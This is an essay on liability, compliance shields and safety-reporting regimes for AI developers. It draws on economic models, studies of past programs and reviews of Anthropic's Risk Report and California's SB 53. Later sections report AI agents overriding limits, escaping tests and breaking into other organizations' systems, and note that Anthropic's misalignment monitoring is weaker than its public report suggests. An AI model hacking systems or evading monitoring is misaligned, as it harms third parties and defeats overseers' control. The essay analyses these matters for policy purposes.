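Shavell's 1983 draft *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* works through an example in which each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies also face a 90 percent chance of being sued and have $80,000 each in assets, the best standard falls to $70. Companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend only the required $70, while the rest spend more to reduce their liability. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard is $86.12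 again.

In that example, obeying the standard doesn't protect a company from lawsuits, so the dangerous companies do more than it requires. If the legislature made the $70 standard a complete shield, they would all cut their spending to $70. The system would then rely on rules alone, and $70 is too low for that. A standard that works well as a legal minimum can therefore be too weak to justify immunity, and a legislature should raise it before making it a shield.

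Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for companies that aren't sure how much care a court will demand. Their 1987 working paper shows that a little uncertainty tends to make companies too careful, because slightly more care greatly improves their chance of avoiding liability. Companies that are very uncertain take too little care, because extra care barely changes that chance. A minimum standard helps when companies are very uncertain, but it adds to the waste when they are already too careful. Where it helps, it should be set below the ideal level of care, since the threat of lawsuits also pushes companies to take care. The draft gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty, and AI developers are probably in much the same position today.

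Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, added a premise that its argument needed. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that Kolstad and colleagues had not explained why liability was needed, because in their model a safety rule alone could produce the ideal level of care. He also showed that Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation no longer holds if courts raise damages to make up for missed lawsuits and all companies are equally rich.

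According to Schmitz, using both a standard and liability can still help if some companies are rich and others poor, because the standard controls the poor ones and liability controls the rich ones. This seems to describe the AI industry well, since developers range from startups to Google. This argument also counts against SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have given immunity only to developers of the most expensive models. Those developers can generally afford to pay damages, so liability should work best on them.

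### When a shield is worth having

The best economic argument for shields is that without them, companies would not sell some useful products. Suppose again that Northmere always pays after an accident, and that it would earn $5 million from the agent before paying for valves or accidents. With the valves, its costs would be $6 million, so it would lose $1 million. Without them it would lose $3 million. Since it would lose money either way, it doesn't sell the agent.

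But suppose cleaner water would also be worth $3 million to people who pay Northmere nothing. The agent's total benefit would be $8 million, $2 million more than the combined cost of the valves and the remaining harm. The policed shield reduces Northmere's costs to $4.4 million, so the company sells the agent with valves and earns $0.6 million, and the public gets cleaner water.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that if courts sometimes hold safe companies liable by mistake, some of those companies will stay out of the market even though their products would do more good than harm. A regulator can encourage them to enter by deciding in advance which companies are safe and protecting those from lawsuits. In their view, the protection should be complete when a product does enough good for people other than its maker, and should otherwise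 only reduce damages. They suggest that complete protection might make sense for vaccines but not for airplanes.

In the model, the regulator examines the company before granting protection, and a filing would not be enough. If Northmere could get its shield just by filing, it would sell the agent without valves and earn $3.4 million. The expected harm would be $8 million, which would cancel the whole benefit.

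Even the policed shield causes a net loss if the agent's only benefit is Northmere's $5 million. Northmere still sells the agent, although the valves and the remaining harm together cost $6 million. Arlen and Kraakman criticize rules that excuse any company that has done its duty. Under such rules, they argue, the company does too much of a dangerous activity because it doesn't pay for the harm that remains. In this example, the policed shield is worth having only if the agent brings other people more than $1 million of benefits that Northmere can't charge for. A developer asking for a shield should have to show what those benefits are.

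### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out reputation. No statute can stop Northmere's customers from leaving after an accident. Even with the shield for filing alone, the valves would be worth their price if an accident also cost Northmere more than about $187 million in lost business. But reputation also makes candor harder, because publishing "four in 200" could lose Northmere a sale the next day, whether or not an accident ever happened.

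It also leaves out insurance. If an insurer charged Northmere the same premium with or without valves, Northmere would lose its reason to fit them. An insurer that inspected the waterworks could offer a discount of up to $6 million for the valves under full liability, but only up to $1.2 million under the filing shield, because the valves would save the insurer no more than that.

A company with limited assets would also behave differently. If Northmere were worth only $100 million, it could never pay more than that in damages, so its expected liability without valves would be $2 million. The valves would reduce that liability by $1.5 million, which is less than they cost, so Northmere would skip them with or without a shield. For such a company, a rule that an inspector enforces before release would do more good than any discount on damages.

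Finally, legal uncertainty can make a company too careful. Suppose Northmere has fitted the valves and could spend another $700,000 on tests that would lower the chance of an accident from 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent. The tests would prevent only $400,000 of expected harm, which is less than they cost. But if they also cut the chance that a jury would find Northmere careless from 50 percent to 10 percent, its expected liability would fall from $1 million to $160,000. Northmere would buy the tests because they would save it $840,000 in liability. An 80 percent shield would reduce that saving to $168,000, so Northmere would not buy them. But if the shield required only a filing, Northmere would no longer have a reason to fit the valves either.

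## What earlier compliance shields did to conduct

Northmere is a hypothetical example, but real employers, chemical companies and pilots have worked for decades under compliance shields or similar programs. Researchers have mostly found little improvement in companies' conduct when a policy, membership or certificate was enough to earn protection or goodwill. Programs that forgive a specific failure if whoever is responsible reports it have a better record. Most of these programs were voluntary, though, so it is hard to tell whether they changed their members' conduct or attracted members who already behaved differently.

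### When judges accept a policy without checking it

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but didn't specify how they should prevent it. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. Some of this was symbolic compliance, meaning policies and documents that look like obedience to the law but don't change conduct. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes compliance offices with no real authority and grievance procedures that employees were afraid to use.

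In *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied how judges treated such policies. They analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students recorded how each judge dealt with 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. The researchers called it "deference" when a judge treated one of these as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

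*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is an extreme example. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common over the period. In the district courts, it appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found none before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30 percent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

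Krieger and colleagues also used the same sample to study who won. Their estimates imply that an employee who otherwise had a 50 percent chance of winning something had about a 25 percent chance if the judge deferred to one policy without examining it, and about a 23 percent chance if the judge examined the policy and found it adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as an approved one, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many policies as they examined and approved.

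This pattern doesn't prove that the policies caused employers to win. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its handbook just to justify the result. But the pattern held when comparing opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees more. The sample leaves out the many disputes that never reached a written opinion, including those employees dropped because the employer's paperwork looked too strong.

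A larger limitation is that the study measured what judges did, not how employers treated their staff. Krieger and colleagues take their evidence on employers from earlier research, which found that employers appointed more women and minorities as managers when someone held them to goals and timetables, and that diversity training and networking programs had little effect.

These policies counted only as evidence, but judges often treated them almost like a presumption. In 1998 the Supreme Court made anti-harassment policies formally relevant in harassment cases. Yet judges deferred to employers' policies even more often in ordinary cases of unequal treatment, where they had to infer the employer's motive. Courts may therefore give compliance special weight even when the legislature has not.

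Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that a company can easily copy the outward signs of a good internal compliance program, and that courts have trouble judging whether the program worked, especially after something has gone wrong. On this account, a company that profits from breaking the law can buy a program and keep breaking the law. An honest company has to buy one too, because a large organization will eventually have an employee who breaks the law.

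Krawiec drew on other people's studies instead of collecting new data. Those studies more strongly support her claim that compliance programs often fail to prevent misconduct than the claim that legal rewards made the programs hollow. Convicted companies also hardly ever get one of the rewards she criticizes, the federal sentencing credit.

### Who joins when nobody checks

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole chemical industry fell. Five years later the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a mandatory program for its members with more than 100 management practices but no pollution limits. A member had to keep reducing waste, for example, but in practice could do so by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the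 result. In the program's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

Responsible Care gave members no statutory protection. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes it as a form of insurance, since a company accused of environmental damage could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Federal law required these plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

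The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming the program made members worse and more confident that it hadn't made them better. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Over the same years the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so an association that looked only at its own members could have called the program a great success.

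Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for differences between companies that joined Responsible Care and those that didn't. They examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used, among other things, whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed. They estimated that membership in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. The estimate is reliable only if early membership in the association affected pollution solely through Responsible Care, and companies that joined years earlier may have differed in other ways.

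However, the program may have prevented accidents. Estimates for the same period range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas neighbors bear much of the harm from emissions, so companies may have followed the program's advice where doing so also saved them money.

Privacy seals also attracted questionable websites. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, charged websites for a seal to display to visitors. According to Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years.

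Benjamin Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* checked TRUSTe's seals against SiteAdvisor's data on a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. It rated 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others, so on these figures the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less.

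TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be right, since a site might have to rewrite its privacy policy and still flood its users with email, as one certified site did when a single test address received 485 messages in a week.

The study has three weaknesses. Spam and spyware are only a rough measure of the privacy practices that TRUSTe certified, and Benjamin Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He compared sites at one point in time, so the results show that worse sites obtained seals but not that a seal made any site behave worse.

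### Adding an outside check

BBBOnline, a competitor with tougher requirements than TRUSTe's, did somewhat better. Sites with its seal were more trustworthy than sites without one, though Benjamin Edelman considered the seal's value limited.

The chemical industry tried a similar remedy in 2005, when its Responsible Care program began requiring members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect either.

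Neither result rules out a small benefit. But the auditors certified management systems, so a plant with good procedures could pass without reducing its emissions, much as PIP passed its audits while selling implants filled with the wrong gel. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report stating that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The two later studies provide little evidence that certification helped it do so.

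New York City tried outside audits of AI with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish the results. The main result is an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

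A published audit gives the employer no protection from a discrimination lawsuit, so the law isn't a compliance shield. But it shows what companies do when they have to publish evidence that a plaintiff could use. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

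The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) makes the same criticism and cites a separate count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

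Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues located reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. New York's hiring tools may be mostly fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had a strong reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to it. Publishing that ratio could cost the employer far more in court than the fine for a first violation, which is at most $500, although fines can accumulate.

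Even a published ratio may be hard to interpret. The law's rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine an algorithm and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify problems with the data's reliability and with which groups the audits cover. They know these audits well but also sell software for conducting them.

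Outside checks had more effect in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess their plants. King and Lenox contrast the institute with Responsible Care because the federal nuclear regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose study they cite, judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His study covers one industry and has no comparison group, and the regulator was also tightening its rules during those years.

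### Forgiving a failure that someone reports

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds, promptly discloses and corrects a violation can avoid most or all of the punitive part of a fine. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, and it covers only the violation that the company reports.

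Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short reported that such companies' plants received less scrutiny from regulators and had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

When Toffel and Short separated plants by past record in the working paper, they found strong evidence of these effects at plants with clean records but none at plants with a history of problems. Self-reporting therefore seems to have helped regulators recognize companies that were already fairly reliable. There is no sign that it reformed the others or that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of them.

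Companies chose to report, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to clean up. They also tended to report minor violations, which involved missing or late paperwork more often, and emissions less often, than the violations regulators usually find. Researchers disagree about what makes companies report. Some evidence suggests that regulators must spend heavily on enforcement before companies will report, but other work found no link between inspections and disclosure.

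Aviation has a similar program for individuals. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a program for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

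The legal protection is limited. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it from another source. The violation must be inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no others in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. It also doesn't affect a passenger's right to sue.

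The program's two million reports suggest that limited protection can get people to admit mistakes. They don't show how many accidents the program prevented, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The number of reports isn't a good measure of danger either, because it can rise just because more pilots learn about the protection.

Ohio in 2018 and Utah in 2021 gave companies with a written cybersecurity program an affirmative defense against some lawsuits over data breaches, provided the program met the law's conditions, usually by following a recognized framework. In Utah, a company loses the defense if it knew of the threat that caused the breach and didn't act within a reasonable time. These laws closely resemble the framework-based defenses that several states have considered for AI, so it would be useful to know how they affected security.

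The effect of Ohio's 2018 data-breach defense on companies' conduct is difficult to measure. A company needs the defense only after a breach and a lawsuit, and many such lawsuits settle before a court decides whether it applies. Comparing reported breaches in Ohio with those in similar states before and after 2018 would give some evidence, but a company with better security may also detect more breaches. Counting the companies that adopted a security framework would be simpler, but would measure only their paperwork.

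### What the more successful programs had in common

The more successful programs may have worked better because an outsider checked companies' claims, because companies faced a real threat of punishment, or because protection depended on disclosing a specific failure. The table compares the programs on each point.

| Program | Outside check | Real threat of punishment | Must disclose a specific failure | Result |
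|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' anti-discrimination policies | Judges could check but often didn't | Yes, though deference weakened it | No | Employers won more cases, and many policies did little for workers |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | Little | No | Slower improvement in pollution, but possibly fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes | Unclear | No | No detectable change from certification |
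| TRUSTe seals | Little after certification | Little | No | Certified sites were worse on average |
| New York hiring audits | Yes, if the employer decided it was covered | Little | No | Few published audits |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes | Yes | No | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgment |
| EPA Audit Policy | Regulators could inspect | Yes | Yes | Improvement at plants with clean records |
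| Aviation reporting | No routine check of reports | Yes | Yes | Many reports, with an unclear effect on accidents |

Having an outside check doesn't distinguish the two groups. Responsible Care had one after 2005 and New York requires one, while NASA doesn't verify most of the reports it receives. A check seems to help when it examines the danger itself and someone will act on a bad result. The audits of chemical companies' management systems met neither condition very well.

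All three programs with better results had a regulator that could impose serious penalties. Without that threat, protection would have been worth little. King also lists impartial evaluation and outside pressure, from governments or campaign groups, among the features that effective industry programs share. But the threat of punishment isn't enough by itself. Employers faced many discrimination lawsuits, and their policies made those lawsuits easier for them to win.

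Symbolic compliance is harder when a company has to disclose a specific failure. An employer can adopt a policy once and cite it in every later case, but a polluter has to give the EPA new information each time it wants leniency, so the regulator learns something even if the company's motives are selfish. The nuclear example suggests that a program can work without such disclosure if inspectors find the failures themselves.

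Eight programs are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since those with a strong regulator differ from the rest in many other ways. Their results also measure different things, and a study of court opinions can't show how TRUSTe's websites would have behaved under a different certifier.

### How much of this applies to AI

The research on judges probably applies well here, to the disadvantage of plaintiffs like Reyes. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked power and when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motive. Reyes is one patient suing a company, and a court can't directly observe how safe Northmere's agent was on the night of the accident. A long safety protocol would give the judge something visible to rely on, whether or not anyone at Northmere followed it.

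Reporting programs also seem to suit AI, because many of its failures are distinct events. An agent that escapes from a test or overrides a dosing limit does so at a particular time and leaves logs. Other developers could use a report of the failure, just as TWA's pilots could have used United's warning.

But AI developers and their engineers face different incentives from pilots. A Northmere engineer who reported four overrides might lose her job, and the company might lose customers, even if the regulator forgave both. The aviation and environmental programs also exclude the worst cases, so they offer no evidence about what would happen if a government forgave a developer whose agent had attacked another company or poisoned forty people. If the EPA's experience is a guide, careful developers would improve after reporting, but careless ones might not.

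The nuclear institute may be the closest precedent for the largest AI developers, because there are only a few of them and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all. But King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they could share their problems with little competitive harm, while AI developers compete fiercely. The nuclear regulator could also shut down a reactor and did so, whereas the European Commission had not used its power to recall a model by early December 2026.

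Researchers would also find it harder to tell whether an AI shield was working. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because every large plant had to report the same chemicals in the same units. AI developers largely choose their own tests. Northmere's four overrides in 200 jobs can't be compared with a competitor's one in 500 unless both companies used similar jobs and counted overrides the same way. To learn whether a shield made AI safer, and not just how many documents it produced, researchers would need common measurements from developers inside and outside it.

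## What AI developers' documents show so far

Most of the evidence on developers' documents concerns how much companies publish rather than whether it is true. Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice seem to publish slightly more than those that didn't, but nobody has shown that signing is the reason. Outside reviewers who read one developer's unpublished risk report agreed with its main conclusion, but they thought less of the developer's monitoring than they would have after reading the public version. Language models can now write plausible compliance documents very cheaply.

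A document can be informative, complete or true without being all three. Northmere's published report was true but gave readers almost no information, because it left out the test figures. A figure of "none in 200" would have been specific but false. If Northmere had published detailed results for fifty other hazards and left out the overrides, the report could have been informative and true, but the waterworks would still have lacked the fact it most needed.

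### Do signatories publish more?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about matters such as training data, risk testing and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers had changed many of the questions, which may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

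Companies that had signed the Code averaged 45 points, 11.2 more than those that hadn't. With so few companies, a single one can change the gap substantially. Excluding IBM, a signatory that scored 95, shrinks it to about 4 points, while excluding AI21 Labs, a non-signatory that scored 66, widens it to about 19. The comparison counts xAI, which scored 14, as a signatory, although it signed only one of the Code's three chapters. Counting it as a non-signatory would also widen the gap to about 19.

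Most of the signatories' advantage came from disclosures about what happens after release, such as usage policies. A usage policy might help Reyes's lawyers argue about whether the waterworks misused the agent, but they couldn't learn from it how often the agent failed.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which an outsider would need to know to interpret the results. If Northmere had trained its agent on the same 200 simulated jobs that it later used as a test, "four in 200" would be little evidence of how the agent handles a job it has never seen.

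The timing makes it unlikely that the Code caused much of the gap. The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, and the researchers finalized the scores before October. Companies had about two months to change their practices after signing, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026.

The gap probably has more to do with which companies signed. In the index, companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more transparent than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation. Of these companies, IBM and Writer signed, while AI21 Labs didn't. Effort also mattered. The seven companies that prepared their own reports for the index averaged about 54 points, while the other six, whose information the researchers had to gather themselves, averaged 25. That difference is more than twice the gap between signatories and non-signatories.

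A German comparison from June 2026 found an even smaller advantage for signatories. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-document company, evaluated 39 language models for use in public administration. They rated the models on tasks such as summarizing documents, on energy use and on the provider's transparency. Signatories averaged 27.6 on transparency and the others 26.3, a difference of about 5 percent. Signatories had no advantage on training data or computing power.

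The German comparison came out about ten months after the first companies signed, so it was more likely to detect an effect than the index was. But it has the same selection problem, and since many providers offer several models, the 39 models amount to far fewer than 39 independent cases.

Both comparisons could also miss a real effect, because they rely on what companies make public. A signatory doesn't have to publish its Model Documentation Form or full Model Report, so it could send regulators excellent documents and score no better than before. The Act's public summary of training data wouldn't separate the two groups either, since providers must publish it whether or not they signed.

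A better test would follow the same companies over time. If signatories gained ten points between two editions of the index and non-signatories gained two, the Code would be a more plausible explanation for the signatories' higher scores than it is now, especially if they had not been improving faster before they signed. An edition covering late 2026 would be the first to show how companies behave when the Commission can fine them.

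### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Developers rarely mention the AI Act when they publish models on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4.2 million "cards", the pages on which owners describe their models, datasets and applications. The cards were collected in September 2026, soon after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, and only 1,394 of them, or 0.033 percent, mentioned the Act.

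Of those, 1,129 made a claim about compliance or who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others passed the responsibility to whoever used it. These statements mostly didn't explain how anyone had complied, so a reader could not check them. One owner argued that the rules for general-purpose models didn't apply because training had used fewer than 10²³ operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

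The tiny share of cards is weak evidence that developers are breaking the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted only explicit mentions in English, and a card can contain everything the Act requires without naming it. Many models on the site are probably too small or specialized for the general-purpose rules, and open-source models are partly exempt. The researchers warn that failing to mention the Act doesn't imply non-compliance. They also didn't separate signatories of the Code from other publishers, so their count can't show whether signing had an effect.

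Two earlier studies they cite are more revealing, because the researchers looked for the information itself. Kapitsaki checked 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that 3.47 percent described where the data came from. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation list for high-risk systems and found that the cards usually gave technical details but largely left out safety information. Neither finding proves a violation, since the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

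Publishing documents could still help if other people read them and complained about the bad ones, but there is little sign of that on Hugging Face. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged a violation of the Act. One user, whom others sometimes reported as a spammer, started ten of them.

### What reviewers learned from Anthropic's unpublished report

To check whether a document is true, an outsider needs access to the facts behind it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, got some of that access in 2026, when Anthropic let it read a fuller, private version of a report published that August. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July. Anthropic writes these reports under its own safety policy. They are separate from the Model Reports that the Code requires, which the public can't read in full, but they address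 many of the same questions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case for low risk into numbered claims, which makes it easier to see where the argument might fail, and includes a section on its limitations. It also contains admissions of failures that could embarrass the company, which a cautious lawyer might have wanted to remove. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the report's sections on how the company trained a model directly on misaligned behavior and let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources.

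In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR the risk that models would act against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

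The report's main conclusion was therefore probably true in July, but it may not stay true for long. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the developer needs a new argument for a more capable model. A court or regulator shouldn't treat METR's agreement as approval of the safeguards.

The private version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade detection. But a company has the most reason, good or bad, to withhold this kind of example, so a public version will tend to look more reassuring than the full one.

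METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could compare the public and private versions but not check either against the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR had much better access for its next project, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

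Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

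The public can't examine much of METR's evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish everything it wrote in October, when it saw little beyond the report. It saw far more in November, but readers could not check much of that evidence for themselves.

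An outside review can also reveal gaps that the company didn't know about. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems, and disclosed three. That disclosure seems to have been honest, but it was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth case after it came across more transcripts while preparing material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

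These reviews cover only one company, which agreed to give METR access. A developer with a worse report would have less reason to agree, and these reviews can't show how truthful that developer's documents are.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. She argues that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. An auditor could disprove a claim such as "four overrides in 200 jobs" by counting. "We take robust measures against overrides" is much harder to disprove, so it is safer for a company that expects an audit. A rule against false statements therefore does little unless another rule requires companies to make statements precise enough to be disproved.

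### California's first year under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. The Illinois bill SB 3444 might have granted developers immunity for complying with the California law, so the quality of those frameworks and reports matters to anyone drafting a compliance shield.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the idea behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait. The law is meant to help by producing evidence. Companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose their reasons, and public officials check their claims.

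By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn something useful. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* proposes much the same test, although the libertarian think tank generally wants lighter regulation than Carnegie's writers do. Nobody outside the government can apply the test properly yet, because the state won't publish anonymized summaries of the incident reports until 2027.

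OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the best-known incident of the year, but state officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if they show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024.

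OpenAI could therefore comply fully with California's reporting rule without telling the state about the breach. It did notify the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organization GovAI, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI points out that the public heard about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that the agents attacked. It recommends that reporting rules also cover near misses and incidents during testing or internal use, and that governments try safe harbors for early, candid reports.

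If Northmere were large enough for SB 53 to apply, it probably wouldn't have to report four overrides in a simulation, but it might have to report the accident that put forty people in hospital. The state would then learn about the hazard from the injuries, although Northmere knew about it before release.

The law is also weak on checking companies' claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief the campaign group ARI published before the law took effect, objected that the law made companies keep their own commitments but gave the state no systematic way to find out whether they did. Officials would have to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. The Carnegie report is friendlier to the law but also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

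After finishing their work on the Carnegie report, several contributors took jobs with organizations that have a stake in the law. One of the writers is now at Anthropic and another is at California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who proposed the certification scheme for developers and advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read the report's praise for the law with some care, though people outside the industry make the same main criticisms as the report.

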